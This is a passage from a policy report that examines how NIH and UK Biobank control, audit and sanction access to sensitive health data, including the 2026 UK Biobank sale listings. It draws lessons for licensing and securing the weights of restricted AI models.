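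NIH has also extended its rules to the people who run the infrastructure. Developers who build platforms for its controlled data must now report incidents within 24 hours, and in September 2025 NIH set security standards for the repositories. A draft policy from December 2025 would expand the use of controlled access, bringing more data under these rules.

The sharpest change came in April 2025, when NIH stopped giving controlled data to institutions in what it calls countries of concern (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela). UK Biobank, by contrast, held a meeting in Beijing in 2019 to encourage Chinese researchers to use its data. Its agreement with collaborators has a much narrower restriction than NIH's, forbidding transfers that would break a British, European or international embargo.

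NIH's rule would have excluded the Chinese hospitals linked to the April 2026 sale listings. It also excludes every honest researcher in the countries it covers, and it does nothing about dishonest researchers at American universities. UK Biobank first learned of the listings from an anonymous researcher, whom it presumes to be in China. Excluding Chinese users might have reduced leaks but also delayed their discovery.

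A country rule is easier to defend for a powerful cyber model, because a foreign government could pressure an institution that never intended to leak anything. The developer should give this reason and not treat an applicant's nationality as evidence of dishonesty. The rule should depend on where the institution is and who can compel it to hand over the weights.

### Audit rights and actual audits

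UK Biobank's main check on institutions is an annual report. Each institution reports the state of the project, confirms that it has registered everyone with access, lists any affiliates or outside processors, and declares that it is following the contract. UK Biobank's oversight committee calls these declarations a "real-time mechanism" for oversight, although institutions make them only once a year. UK Biobank also compares publications with approved projects, but this is unlikely to expose someone who sells the data.

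Under the 2022 contract, the charity may audit an institution, in person or remotely, only if it reasonably believes that a security incident or another serious incident has occurred. It can do so at most once a year and must give reasonable notice, although the notice can take effect immediately in an emergency. The charity pays for the audit unless it finds a serious failing. The right to audit continues after the contract ends, which is useful because former users may still have copies of the data.

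This clause may not allow the audits the oversight committee now wants. The committee recommended selecting institutions according to risk and auditing whether they had deleted old downloads, and wrote that the contract allows this. Under the 2022 wording, UK Biobank would first need grounds to suspect a serious incident. It could argue that refusing to confirm deletion counts as one. But the wording doesn't seem to allow a surprise visit to an institution whose paperwork is in order, though such a visit could reveal that the paperwork is false.

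An audit right may also go unused. The committee's account of the April investigation describes letters, screenshots and an analysis of the datasets on sale, but no visit by UK Biobank staff to any of the hospitals. At Tongji Hospital, for example, the lead researcher reported that an inspection of a temporary employee's storage devices had found no other UK Biobank data. The committee concedes that UK Biobank had little opportunity to verify such accounts independently.

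NIH's agreement has a similar weakness. Institutions and researchers must report their own violations within 24 hours of identifying them, and NIH can then investigate, but the agreement doesn't provide for routine inspections of institutions that report none.

The American statistical data centers largely avoid the problem because the data stay on the Census Bureau's servers, so the Bureau doesn't need to visit a university to find out how the university stores them. A developer that sends out copies of its weights has to rely on inspections instead.

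If a developer has 100 holders and inspects ten at random each year, a holder with poor security has a 10% chance of being inspected in any year and about a 27% chance over three years. Inspecting 20 a year would raise the three-year figure to 49%. Inspectors could find shared passwords, missing logs or a server that anyone on campus can reach, but they would be much less likely to find a copy of the weights on a memory stick in somebody's flat.

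A weights licence should therefore allow inspections at short notice and without grounds for suspicion. It should also require the holder to record every login and copy, and to send these records to the developer automatically. An employee who wants to leak the file may still get around this record-keeping, but doing so is harder than filing a false annual report.

### From warnings to bans

Most sanctions begin with a letter. If a publication doesn't match the approved project, or its authors don't include the registered researchers, UK Biobank asks the institution to explain. In spring 2026 it also wrote to Soochow University after tracing a screenshot in a Chinese company's training materials to one of the university's projects. It demanded that the university get the material removed, confirm deletion and explain its relationship with the company.

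The next step is suspension, which UK Biobank can impose when an institution misses its annual report. The institution can't download more data or use the platform until it submits the report. After three months, UK Biobank can end the contract. In *UKB-RAP*, a notice to researchers about reopening the platform, UK Biobank makes access conditional on training, annual reports and confirmed data deletion for finished projects. It also tells researchers that posting participants' data with their code is a material breach and that it will apply sanctions.

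The charity has used this power. SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* reports that some researchers remained barred because they hadn't removed participants' data from private code repositories. The sanction is well designed because researchers want access, know what they must do to get it back, and can do it quickly. It works much less well on someone who already has all the data they wanted.

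For serious breaches, UK Biobank can indefinitely exclude the researchers and everyone else at their institution. It can also inform their employer, funders and regulators. After the April listings, it banned four Chinese hospitals: Second Xiangya, Beijing Chao-Yang, China-Japan Union and Tongji.

Two of those bans show why a custodian should separate suspension from punishment. One listing included a screenshot with identifiers from a project that Beijing Chao-Yang was running with China-Japan Union. Beijing Chao-Yang's lead researcher then contacted the seller and examined a dataset, which differed from the one the project had received. UK Biobank's analysts traced that dataset to a project led by another hospital, in Shanghai. They still couldn't explain the screenshot, and UK Biobank did not rule out revisiting the bans.

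By then, a minister had named both hospitals in the House of Lords. Cutting off their access at once was reasonable, because nobody knew how much more data might get out. But naming them before the investigation had finished was a punishment in itself, and UK Biobank can't undo it by restoring their accounts. A developer should be able to suspend access within minutes, but should give the institution a hearing before announcing a ban.

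Whoever imposes a ban also has to decide how far it should reach. Second Xiangya is part of Central South University, which has its own UK Biobank projects. UK Biobank banned the hospital and planned to seek assurances from the university. A wider ban would have given the university a stronger reason to supervise its hospitals, but it would also have punished researchers unconnected with the leak.

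UK Biobank apparently intends to use sanctions more often. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), it will check the identities, qualifications and data management of researchers and institutions, look for violations more actively, and punish them more severely. The monitoring will probably matter more than the severity, because a harsh sanction has little effect on people who don't expect to be caught.

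### Criminal penalties

A ban is a weak threat to someone who is about to leave research. Statistical agencies can also threaten people with prosecution.

| Basis | Whom it covers | What it forbids | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title 13 of the US Code | Census Bureau staff and researchers who take its oath | Revealing confidential information about a person or business | Five years in prison and a $250,000 fine |
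| UK Digital Economy Act 2017 | People who receive personal information under its research powers | Passing it on without authority | Two years in prison and a fine |
| Section 170, UK Data Protection Act 2018 | Anyone | Knowingly or recklessly obtaining, keeping or disclosing personal data without the responsible organisation's consent, or offering such data for sale | A fine |
| Contract alone | The institution that signed | Breaking the terms | Damages, termination and a ban |

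The first two laws suit those agencies because they know exactly who has access, train those people, and can warn each of them in person about prison. Section 170 can apply more broadly, even to someone who never signed anything, such as an unregistered student who uses a colleague's account, but a court can't send that person to prison under it.

The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the British law, has prosecuted employees under section 170 for looking up people's records without a work reason. Those cases are fairly easy because the employer's logs usually show who opened the record and the suspect is in Britain. On 29 April 2026, its criminal investigators contacted UK Biobank to find out whether someone had committed a section 170 offence in connection with the listings. They were not investigating UK Biobank itself.

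A prosecution under section 170 might be difficult because the section only protects personal data, and UK Biobank has spent years arguing that researchers shouldn't be able to work out who its participants are. Its contract requires institutions to handle the records as if they were personal data, but that doesn't determine their status in criminal law. A defendant could quote the charity's reassurances to argue that the records aren't personal data. Prosecutors could reply with the Guardian's test and the regulator's broad view of what counts as personal data, but they would have to persuade the court not to fully believe the charity's public statements.

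Model weights would rarely count as personal data and are not census returns, so a developer would have to rely on general laws against hacking and the theft of trade secrets. American federal law allows up to ten years in prison for stealing a trade secret, and a licence would help show that the developer had tried to keep the weights secret. But prosecutors must also show that the thief intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically, which is easier to prove when someone sells the weights than when a researcher uploads them in the belief that everyone should have them.

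### Leakers abroad and leakers without names

UK Biobank's contract gives English courts exclusive jurisdiction. Before suing, both sides must negotiate, refer the dispute to senior staff and then try mediation. The time limits for these steps total 50 business days. Either side can ask a court in England and Wales for an urgent order in the meantime, but that doesn't remove a listing from a Chinese website. A weights licence should let the developer seek urgent orders in any country where a copy might appear.

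The April listings came down through cooperation, without a lawsuit. In *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, Murray (2026) thanked the Chinese government for its quick help. UK Biobank also hired a Chinese law firm to send removal notices, and Alibaba, which owns the marketplace, set up automatic searches for new listings. Achieving this within about a week of the first tip was impressive, but it depended on a foreign government that wanted to help and a company that could delete the advertisements. If someone posts weights on a peer-to-peer file-sharing network, there is no company to ask to remove them.

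Removing an advertisement does not punish the seller. Britain has no extradition treaty with China, so a British prosecution would be mostly symbolic unless the suspect travelled. A Chinese hospital may discipline its own employee, and losing access to UK Biobank gives it a reason to. The institution's reaction is therefore probably a stronger deterrent for individuals abroad than any British law.

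The hospital can only react if somebody traces the leak to it. UK Biobank is fairly good at tracing leaks because it gives each project its own set of participant identifiers. Its analysts traced one listing from a screenshot, but they couldn't conclusively link a sample dataset from another anonymous informant to any project. A successful trace identifies only the project, so UK Biobank had to rely on the hospitals to say which person had taken the data. In two cases it was somebody who had borrowed an account.

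A developer that marks each copy of its weights could try to trace leaks in the same way. It should also stop researchers from sharing accounts, for example by requiring a physical security key at each login. Colleagues can still lend each other a key, but the owner will notice that it is missing.

A rough rule shows how much tracing matters. Someone who leaks for money has a reason not to do it if

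chance of detection × cost of punishment > gain from the leak

If a buyer offers a temporary employee £20,000 for a health dataset, and losing their career would cost the employee £100,000, a detection rate just over 20% makes the expected loss larger than the payment. If a buyer offers £5 million for the weights of a strong cyber model, the same detection rate would require a punishment as bad for the leaker as losing about £25 million. No employer or private contract can impose that on an ordinary person. A long prison sentence might come close, but only if the leaker lives somewhere that would enforce it.

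The rule also depends on leakers caring about money and their own future. Someone acting out of conviction may accept the punishment, and someone working for a foreign government may expect protection from it. Sanctions won't be enough to deter these people, so the developer also has to make the theft itself difficult.

### Terms for a weights licence

Most of the contract language would be easy to copy. A developer could require an institution's signature, name every user, forbid onward transfer, and adopt UK Biobank's 24-hour deadline for reporting suspected incidents. NIH's rule for lead researchers who change jobs is also worth copying. The researcher has to close the project before moving, and the new employer must then apply and accept the agreement itself. Otherwise the researcher could take the weights to an institution that hadn't agreed to any of the terms.

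The developer should also make the individual researcher a party to the agreement, as NIH does. The researcher probably couldn't pay large damages, but a court could issue an order against them personally, and having signed would make it harder for them to claim ignorance later.

Federal law gives NIH data some protections that a contract can't. A Certificate of Confidentiality covers the data and generally forbids researchers to reveal identifiable information about participants, even in legal proceedings. A private agreement can require a university to resist a court's demand for a copy of the model weights, but it can't give the university the right to refuse.

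NIH also has leverage as a funder. Many American universities depend on its grants for much of their medical research, so they have good reason to respond when it contacts them, even if they care little about a particular dataset. UK Biobank doesn't have this leverage, although its contract lets it report a researcher to funders that do. A developer could include such a clause, but the funder would decide whether a breach of an AI company's licence was its concern.

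A developer can threaten to withhold access to its next model, which may work on a university group whose work is studying AI. Several developers could strengthen the threat by recognising one another's bans, so that a careless institution lost access to all their models. They would need an independent appeal process, because a mistake like the one that may have happened with Beijing Chao-Yang would then shut a group out of the whole field. They would also need legal advice, since competition authorities may object when rival companies agree on whom to refuse.

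No version of the licence would bind a stranger who downloads a leaked copy, because that person never agreed to it. A developer might be able to sue some of these people under copyright or trade-secret law, but could spend years finding them and arguing about which country's law applies. If a model is so dangerous that passing it on should carry a prison sentence, a legislature would have to make that a crime, as Congress did for disclosing census records.

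## What the breach records show

Custodians can sanction only the violations they find, so it matters how many they find. They have published a fair amount about the violations they know of, but a count means little without the number of access approvals and some idea of how thoroughly anyone checked for violations.

### dbGaP from 2007 to 2018

By 1 July 2018, NIH had recorded 38 violations in 42,292 dbGaP approvals, or about one in 1,100. An earlier count, in NIH's *Genomic Data Sharing*, was 27 reported violations in nearly 21,000 approved requests from over 3,300 investigators.

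Over this period, recorded violations fell from 27 in the first 21,000 or so approvals (0.13%) to 11 in the next 21,000 (0.05%). Researchers may have become more careful, and NIH fixed several software faults. But NIH may also have noticed a smaller share of violations as the number of users grew, and we can't tell from the counts which explanation is right.

NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* describes each of the 38 cases in a few lines. NIH sorts them into seven data submission incidents, 24 research or access incidents, two security incidents and five breaches of a publication embargo. These headings don't show who made the mistake. "Research or data access", for example, includes both a user who emailed unencrypted data and NIH staff who set up a file wrongly. Sorting the same descriptions by who went wrong gives roughly this:

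| Who went wrong | What they did | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| NIH's staff, committees or software | Mislabelled or misconfigured files, approved requests by mistake, missed a required check | 12 |
| Researchers who submitted data | Included people who hadn't consented, used weak identifier codes, put data in an open archive, set the wrong embargo | 8 |
| Approved users | Did research they hadn't described in their request | 7 |
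| Approved users | Sent, posted or stored data where the rules didn't allow it | 5 |
| Approved users | Published or presented results too early | 4 |
| Approved users or their institutions | Changed employer without reapplying, or ran a vulnerable computer system | 2 |

NIH and the people supplying the data seem to have caused about half of the violations, though the division is approximate because some cases involved more than one party. One investigator submitted records from 77 people who hadn't agreed to broad sharing, and 64 users had downloaded them before NIH asked for the copies to be destroyed. Twice, NIH swapped the labels on a pair of datasets, so that data for non-profit research appeared to be open to companies as well. A software bug once turned a committee's refusal into an approval, and the applicant downloaded the data. An AI developer could likewise lose control of its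 model weights through a fault in its own download page, even if its review committee was excellent.

In only six of the 38 cases did data become available to people whom NIH hadn't approved. One case involved the refused applicant. In three others, one user put data on a sharing site, where three unapproved people downloaded it, another gave data to a journal's editors for peer review, and a third posted information about participants on a public database website. The last two cases involved the Sequence Read Archive, an open database. In one, a submitter uploaded human DNA sequences while an NIH filter that should have blocked them was switched off, and NIH also had to get the data removed from public archives in Europe and Japan. In the other, NIH discovered that people could work out human sequences from microbial data in the archive.

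None of the 38 descriptions mentions a theft or a sale, but they cover only violations that somebody noticed, so they could omit a carefully hidden theft.

### How NIH finds out

The descriptions indicate who noticed the problem in about ten of the 38 cases. Eight came to light through users or submitters, and NIH found the other two through its own checks. In one of the eight, a trainee asked NIH how to credit a dataset in a conference presentation, which is how NIH learned that the trainee had submitted the abstract before the embargo ended.

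The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined the years after 2018. GAO's *Human Genomic Data* (2025) covers 40 confirmed violations between July 2018 and May 2024, in the various genomic repositories that NIH maintains or supports. Ten of these were publications that failed to cite the NIH database, which GAO doesn't regard as a security matter. The rest were:

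- seven security breaches, such as compromised servers
- seven cases of research outside the approved request
- three breaches of limits on how researchers could reuse the data
- three cases of unapproved people using the data
- three cases of data that still contained identifiers
- seven miscellaneous cases, such as institutions storing data on badly protected servers.

The security breaches are the biggest change from the earlier record, which included one vulnerable system that its owner fixed before anyone got in.

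GAO doesn't report the number of approvals for the same six years, so its figures don't give an exact rate. It reports about 47,200 requests in the 2023 fiscal year, and NIH approved around 78% of them. Those roughly 37,000 approvals are nearly as many as dbGaP granted in its first eleven years, though part of the increase comes from counting more repositories than dbGaP. About seven violations a year against tens of thousands of approvals would put the recorded rate near 0.02%, well below the earlier 0.09%.

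NIH has confirmed fewer than ten violations each year, even as approvals have grown enormously. It seems unlikely that researchers became several times more honest or careful, which suggests that the count depends heavily on NIH's ability to find violations. Its committees relied on annual renewal requests, final project reports, researchers who reported themselves, and whistleblowers. NIH did not check whether holders had encrypted the data or locked up the server. All of Us is an exception, because it runs random audits and its platform alerts staff when someone moves a large amount of data.

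NIH officials told GAO that none of the 40 violations involved countries of concern, although researchers in those countries made about 7% of the requests in 2023. If they broke the rules as often as everyone else, about three of the 40 cases would have involved them on average, and there would be about a 5% chance of finding none. These researchers may have been more careful, perhaps because they expected more suspicion. NIH may also find it harder to learn about violations in those countries, especially from whistleblowers, who would have to contact an American agency.

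GAO recommended that NIH monitor compliance proactively, and now considers the recommendation implemented. NIH's September 2025 standards for repositories require logs, audits and identity checks, and repositories must comply fully from 25 February 2026. If the recorded breach rate rises over the next few years, better detection will be a likely explanation. An AI developer should expect the same when it improves its logging, and shouldn't reward the responsible team for keeping reported incidents low.

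### UK Biobank data on GitHub

A custodian can find breaches when the evidence is on the public internet, as UK Biobank has done. Journals often require researchers to publish the code behind their results, and most put it on a code-sharing website such as GitHub. Someone who uploads a whole project folder can easily include participants' data along with the code. The charity first found data exposed this way in 2022, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*.

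UK Biobank sent GitHub 80 legal notices between July and December 2025, according to The Next Web's *UK Biobank’s 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba*. Rocher and Morley describe one carelessly uploaded file with millions of hospital diagnoses and appointment dates for over 400,000 participants, at least four-fifths of the people in the study.

More than 22,000 researchers have used UK Biobank's data, according to Rocher and Morley. If each of the 80 notices concerned a different researcher, about 0.4% of researchers had exposed data. UK Biobank had supplied downloads to more than 4,000 projects by 2024, so 80 notices would come to about 2% of projects. Most projects lasted three years, which gives about 0.7% per project per year.

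That is close to the 1% annual leak rate in the earlier invented example, but the agreement is partly luck. The estimate may be too high, because several notices may concern the same project, and the notices the charity sent in six months may cover several years of uploads. The charity has also missed an unknown number of exposures, which would make the estimate too low.

medConfidential (2026), a British group that campaigns on medical privacy, thinks the total is much larger. It refers to hundreds of known instances and claims that UK Biobank has privately admitted to more than 500 others. If each of those 500 involved a different project, they would amount to one project in eight. This is a critic's account of a private briefing, and an "instance" could be much smaller than a dataset covering 400,000 people, so the claim is a reason for UK Biobank to publish a full list rather than a figure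 to rely on.

dbGaP's record looks incomplete even when compared with only the 80 notices. Its users write code and publish in the same sorts of journals, yet NIH recorded only one user who had posted data on a public website in eleven years. File size can explain some of the difference, since raw genetic files are often too large to upload by accident, while a table of diagnoses is not. But dbGaP also distributes tables of health data, and it would be surprising if only one person had ever uploaded one by mistake.

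UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* made the charity's checking tool compulsory and required researchers to register all their public code accounts by 30 April 2026, including those on smaller sites such as Gitee and Zenodo. The charity then knows where to look, though someone who wants to hide an account won't register it.

A researcher is less likely to upload a large weights file with code by accident, because the file can be thousands of times bigger than the code. The more realistic accident is uploading a password or access key for the server that stores the weights. A developer could adapt UK Biobank's checking tool to look for these, and should cancel any exposed key immediately as well as deleting it from GitHub.

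### The sale listings of April 2026

On 14 April 2026, UK Biobank received an anonymous email saying that someone was selling participants' data on Xianyu, Alibaba's consumer marketplace. Staff searched the site over the next three days and found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. The vast majority offered either analysis help or summary statistics that anyone could download. Some listings also mentioned other health studies, including All of Us, so UK Biobank warned the organisations that run them.

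Three listings appeared to offer records on individual participants:

1. One described tables covering all 500,000 participants, including coded diagnoses. UK Biobank staff approached the seller as a potential buyer and received screenshots, which its analysts traced to a project at Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead researcher said that a postgraduate who wasn't registered on it had used a registered colleague's login, exported the data and advertised them.
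2. Another advertised code for extracting protein measurements. This was the listing with a screenshot from Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital's project and a dataset from Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital.
3. The last was too vague to trace, so a firm that monitors the internet for UK Biobank obtained an extract of the data. Analysts linked it to Tongji Hospital. The lead researcher there said that a temporary employee, also unregistered, had got in through a registered researcher's account.

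The second case is the strangest because one listing led to two unrelated projects. The seller may have collected data from several sources, which would suggest a trade in UK Biobank data rather than an isolated leak. But an innocent explanation for the screenshot may still turn up.

The Next Web's headline that 500,000 genomes were on sale appears to be wrong. UK Biobank's oversight committee describes tables of data, and the charity has never allowed researchers to download its whole-genome sequences. In 2024 it also marked its other files as non-downloadable. Researchers could still export their own results, however. Nobody checked the exported files, and the committee believes that the people involved altered participants' records before exporting them.

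UK Biobank set up a response team within two hours of the warning email. Its chief executive heard the next afternoon, the government on 20 April and the full board on 21 April. But the charity did not close the platform until 23 April, nine days after the warning, and did so at the government's request. It needed some time to confirm that the listings were real, but it had done so by the middle of the second day. An AI developer should stop all exports first and investigate afterwards, because a second copy of the weights could get out during the delay. If the alarm proved false, researchers would lose only a few days' work.

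Telling the participants took even longer. UK Biobank sent its last batch of letters on 7 May, more than three weeks after the tip. It had spread 313,000 emails over four days, partly to keep spam filters from blocking them and partly so staff could answer replies. Many participants had already heard the news from the media, and the committee found that this upset them more than anything else. Before lending out the first copy of its weights, an AI developer would need a tested list of people to warn about a breach.

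Very few participants left UK Biobank, even after a serious breach. The committee counted 158 confirmed withdrawals by 22 May, out of about 425,000 participants whom UK Biobank could contact. Slightly more, 166, had left after earlier reports that Chinese researchers could use the data.

### What the monitoring missed

UK Biobank was already paying a firm to search the internet and the dark web, and it had its own ways of looking for exposed data, but none of these searches found any of the listings. An independent expert appointed by the committee concluded that UK Biobank might never have learned of the sales without the tip. The sellers had named UK Biobank in advertisements on a public website, so few deliberate leaks are likely to be easier to find.

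Someone would also have had to check the advertisements after finding them. A keyword search would have produced more than 50 false alarms for every real case, because only three of the more than 160 listings appeared to be selling participants' records. The monitoring firm later obtained five datasets from sellers, and four were public statistics. A custodian therefore needs both software that can search for its name and people who can recognise its data.

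A second anonymous informant wrote on 25 April about MUMDATA, a Chinese company that sells data analysis and training. Devlin (2026), in *More private health records of UK Biobank volunteers appear on Chinese website*, reported further listings four days later. By then the case was in the news, so people knew what to look for and whom to tell. Custodians could encourage such tips at any time by giving informants a safe way to write in and perhaps paying a reward.

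Much of the story remains unverified. UK Biobank is relying mainly on the lead researchers' account of who exported the data, and they had a reason to blame someone outside the official project team. It doesn't know the sellers' motives or who stood to gain. In early June, it was still reviewing activity logs going back to mid-2024, and those logs may be incomplete.

The claim that nobody bought the data is also less certain than it sounds. Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026) reports the minister's statement that "the vendor" didn't believe there had been any purchases. But Xianyu doesn't deliver files, so sellers send them by other means, such as an online storage service, and could arrange payment elsewhere too. It is plausible that nobody bought data through those three listings, but someone else could still have a copy.

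### How to read a clean record

Before 14 April 2026, UK Biobank could presumably have said that it knew of no sales of its data. Other custodians may be able to say the same today, but that is reassuring only if they would have found out about a sale.

GAO reported that, as of September 2024, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, had identified no security incidents in genomic research at any of its centers. One of these, the National Center for Health Statistics, runs a research data center where researchers use restricted genetic data from a national health survey at a secure location. The data center approved only 12 requests for these data between fiscal year 2018 and GAO's review.

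Twelve approvals are too few to show that violations are rare. If one project in five broke the rules and CDC caught every violation, it would still have about a 7% chance of seeing none in 12. Even a data center that caught every violation would need about 3,300 approvals with none to be 95% confident that its violation rate was below dbGaP's recorded 0.09%.

CDC's programmes also differ in how closely they check for misuse. Staff of one child development study visit researchers at least once every two years to review their security. A birth defects study relies on researchers to certify that they follow the rules and to report their own misuse. A lack of reported breaches is therefore modest evidence that things are going well in the first study, but hardly any evidence in the second.

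The same caution applies to the Census Bureau's data centers and the secure platforms in Britain. Their design prevents some of the violations in dbGaP's record, since a researcher who never receives a file can't email it to a journal, but people can still lend each other accounts or photograph a screen. An agency that promises secrecy also has a motive to keep small lapses quiet. A clean record would be more convincing if the agency published the number of projects, the checks it had carried out and the minor problems it had found, because an agency that reports some minor problems is probably checking properly.

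### What small rates add up to

A violation rate of 0.09% sounds negligible, but it applies to each approval. If *p* is the chance of a violation per approval and *n* is the number of approvals, the chance of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At NIH's recorded rate, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 approvals is 59%. If NIH learns of only one violation in twenty, the true rate is about 1.8%, and 1,000 approvals would produce 18 violations on average. The same calculation for leaks uses the six cases in which data became available to unapproved people.

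| Chance of at least one | 100 approvals | 1,000 approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Violation, at the recorded rate | 9% | 59% |
| Violation, if NIH finds one in twenty | 84% | Almost 100% |
| Leak, at the recorded rate | 1.4% | 13% |
| Leak, if NIH finds one in twenty | 25% | 94% |

The last two rows matter most for model weights. A researcher who strays from the approved project or publishes too early may cause trouble but does not release the weights, while a single leak could make them available to everyone.

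The formula treats approvals as independent, which they aren't. In NIH's earlier count, each investigator had about six approvals, so one careless person could account for several violations. Some of the leaks were the fault of NIH or a submitter, and those wouldn't necessarily become more common with more users. So the percentages are rough, and the assumption that NIH finds one violation in twenty is only an illustration.

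But the table shows that the estimated chance of a leak depends heavily on that assumption. For a developer planning 100 approvals, the chance is either small enough to accept for many models or about one in four, and the recorded violations aren't enough to determine which. Measuring the detection rate would be more useful than counting violations for several more years.

One way to estimate it is to have two teams search separately and see how often they find the same things. If one team finds 60 exposed files, another finds 50, and 30 are on both lists, the estimated total is

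60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

Together the teams have found 80, so about 20 have not been found. If both teams tend to find the easy cases, the true number will be higher. UK Biobank could try this method for data on code websites by comparing its own list with those of outside researchers. It wouldn't work for private sales, because neither group would find any.

A custodian could test its monitoring by asking a trusted researcher to export a harmless file that looks like participants' data, or to post an advertisement for it, and seeing whether anyone raised the alarm. Twenty such tests would give only a rough estimate of how often the monitoring fails, but if it missed 15 of them, the custodian would know it had a serious problem.

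### Careless, dishonest and outside actors

The evidence about careless people is reasonably good. Anyone with hundreds of users should expect some mistakes, which tend to come to light because honest people report them or leave them in public view. The record also supports fairly cheap remedies, such as checking uploads and making sure that a refusal can't turn into an approval. A developer should also apply these to its own staff, because many of dbGaP's problems began at NIH.

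The evidence about dishonest people is much weaker. UK Biobank learned of the three listings only because the sellers advertised to strangers and another researcher happened to see it. Someone who already has a buyer doesn't need to advertise, so three is a minimum, and nothing in the record sets a useful upper limit. The share of researchers who steal data could therefore be higher than the roughly one in 10,000 implied by three listings among the 28,582 researchers UK Biobank emailed when it closed the platform.

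According to the lead researchers, at least two of the sellers had never gone through UK Biobank's vetting, so the number of approved people also understates how many had access. For example, a lab might have five registered members and another ten who know someone's password.

The risk from outside attackers is the hardest to assess. The oversight committee found that hacking played no part in the April sales, and dbGaP recorded no break-ins before July 2018. The seven security breaches GAO reported show that intruders or faulty protection have since become a real problem for holders of NIH data. Some outsiders may also try to gain access by applying for it. NIH stopped accepting new requests from countries of concern partly because a few requests had raised doubts about the applicants' identities.

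Using these figures as an estimate for model weights would be a mistake. US intelligence agencies have warned that foreign governments want Americans' genetic data, so some capable attackers may already have tried to steal it. But governments can collect genetic data from many places, including hospitals and testing companies. A restricted model might have only a few dozen holders, so each should expect more attempts. Before sending the weights to an institution, the developer should hire people to try to break into its servers.

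## Download or secure platform

A custodian that sends out copies of its data has to worry about the security of every computer holding one. Keeping the data on a secure research platform avoids much of this problem, because the custodian has one place to defend and can cut off a user within minutes. However, researchers cannot analyze the data with their own computers and software, and their work stops if the platform closes.

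### Three kinds of platform

The US research data centers require researchers to travel to a secure room, even though the records are on the Census Bureau's servers. The room gives the Bureau some control over what happens around the screen, though it does little to protect the servers. Colleagues without clearance can't look over the researcher's shoulder, and anyone taking photographs risks being noticed.

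A remote desktop lets researchers work from their own offices, which is far more convenient than travelling to a center. The server sends a picture of a desktop over the internet and receives keystrokes and mouse movements. The files stay on the server, and the operator switches off printing and copying to the user's machine. However, the operator can't tell who else is in the room or stop the user from photographing a table of diagnoses. Photographs pose little threat to model weights, because copying a 140-gigabyte model would take about 56 million of them if each captured 5,000 characters of the file, written out as letters and digits.

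OpenSAFELY, a British platform that started in 2020 for research on Covid-19, keeps researchers away from individual records altogether. It works with the records of English family doctors, which stay in the data centres of the companies that supply the doctors' software. A study goes roughly like this:

1. The researcher writes a program that specifies which patients and which facts the study needs.
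2. OpenSAFELY's software invents records with the same layout, and the researcher tests the program on them.
3. The platform runs the program on the real records.
4. Staff check the resulting tables and graphs before releasing them.

This resembles the Census Bureau's validation server, with much of the manual work automated. OpenSAFELY also publishes a log of the programs it runs, so outsiders can see how researchers are using the records. The main drawback is that researchers can't look through the data for obvious errors. For example, if a clinic enters every unknown date of birth as 1 January, someone has to think to check for it.

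### UK Biobank's move to a platform

When UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012, it let them download the data because the software for today's secure platforms didn't exist. In 2019 Wellcome, the government agency UK Research and Innovation and four companies agreed to pay for sequencing the whole genomes of all 500,000 participants. This would produce petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), which made downloading impractical. Wellcome also provided £20 million for a platform. According to UK Biobank, the four companies got access in late 2020 and all other researchers in September 2021.

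UK Biobank now manages 30 petabytes of data, SC Media reports. Sending all of it over a constant 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about nine months. A model with 70 billion parameters, another word for weights, could take up 140 gigabytes, which would take only 19 minutes to send at a tenth of that speed. The size of its data forced UK Biobank to build a platform. Model weights are small enough to download, so an AI developer would build one only if it decided the extra security was worth the trouble.

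For almost three years, UK Biobank required researchers to analyse whole genomes on its platform but let them download most other data. In May 2024 it decided to make the platform the default, and by the end of August it had marked the files it supplied to thousands of existing projects as non-downloadable.

Those marks applied to files rather than to their contents, so someone could copy participants' records into a new file and export it as a result, as apparently happened before the sale listings came to light in April 2026. In March, medConfidential had complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that the platform seemed to have no output checking and that nobody independent had assessed it against the Five Safes. A weights platform with the same flaw would let a user save the model under a new name and download it.

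Imaging groups outside the UK objected to moving to the platform, saying it lacked the tools they needed. Such groups often rely on long chains of programs that they have adapted to their own computers, and rebuilding these elsewhere can take months. UK Biobank also thought the platform wasn't ready for some image analyses and other very large computations, so it granted exemptions. By 2026, about 200 institutions had exemptions, most of them valid until the end of that year.

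The exemptions were reasonable, but they left participants' data at about 200 institutions, even though the platform was supposed to make storing it there unnecessary. An AI developer whose platform can't run the software that researchers use would likewise have to choose between turning away good projects and sending out copies of the weights.

### The closure and the slow reopening

UK Biobank began shutting the platform down at 10:45 on 23 April 2026, half an hour before it expected the minister to speak in Parliament. The shutdown ended every analysis in progress. At 12:15 it emailed researchers to say it hoped to reopen the platform in early May.

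The original plan was fairly modest. Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* reports that UK Biobank intended to limit the size of files leaving the platform and monitor exports daily until an automated checking system was ready. It later decided that nothing should leave without going through an airlock, a holding area where somebody or something inspects the file. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* adds controls on uploads from untrusted sources and sets three conditions for access:

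- outside experts had to vouch for the platform's security
- the public bodies that supply health records had to be satisfied with it
- each project and institution had to be up to date with its obligations to the charity.

UK Biobank planned to reopen in phases from September, at first letting researchers analyse data but not download results. Manual checks would allow a few downloads later in the year, and automated checks would allow the rest from early 2027. In September, researchers were still asking when they could log in. On 22 October, Collins announced that an independent security firm had approved the platform. But Caixin reported on 13 November that UK Biobank was still waiting for permission from the government and the bodies responsible for the health records.

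The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), an invitation to a user meeting on 16 December, refers to the dataset "reopening" and says the meeting will include news of the "staged reopening", but doesn't say whether anyone can use the platform yet. The reopening was therefore either close or in its early stages, nearly eight months after a closure that UK Biobank had expected to last a few weeks. Most researchers will probably have to wait until 2027 to take away all their results.

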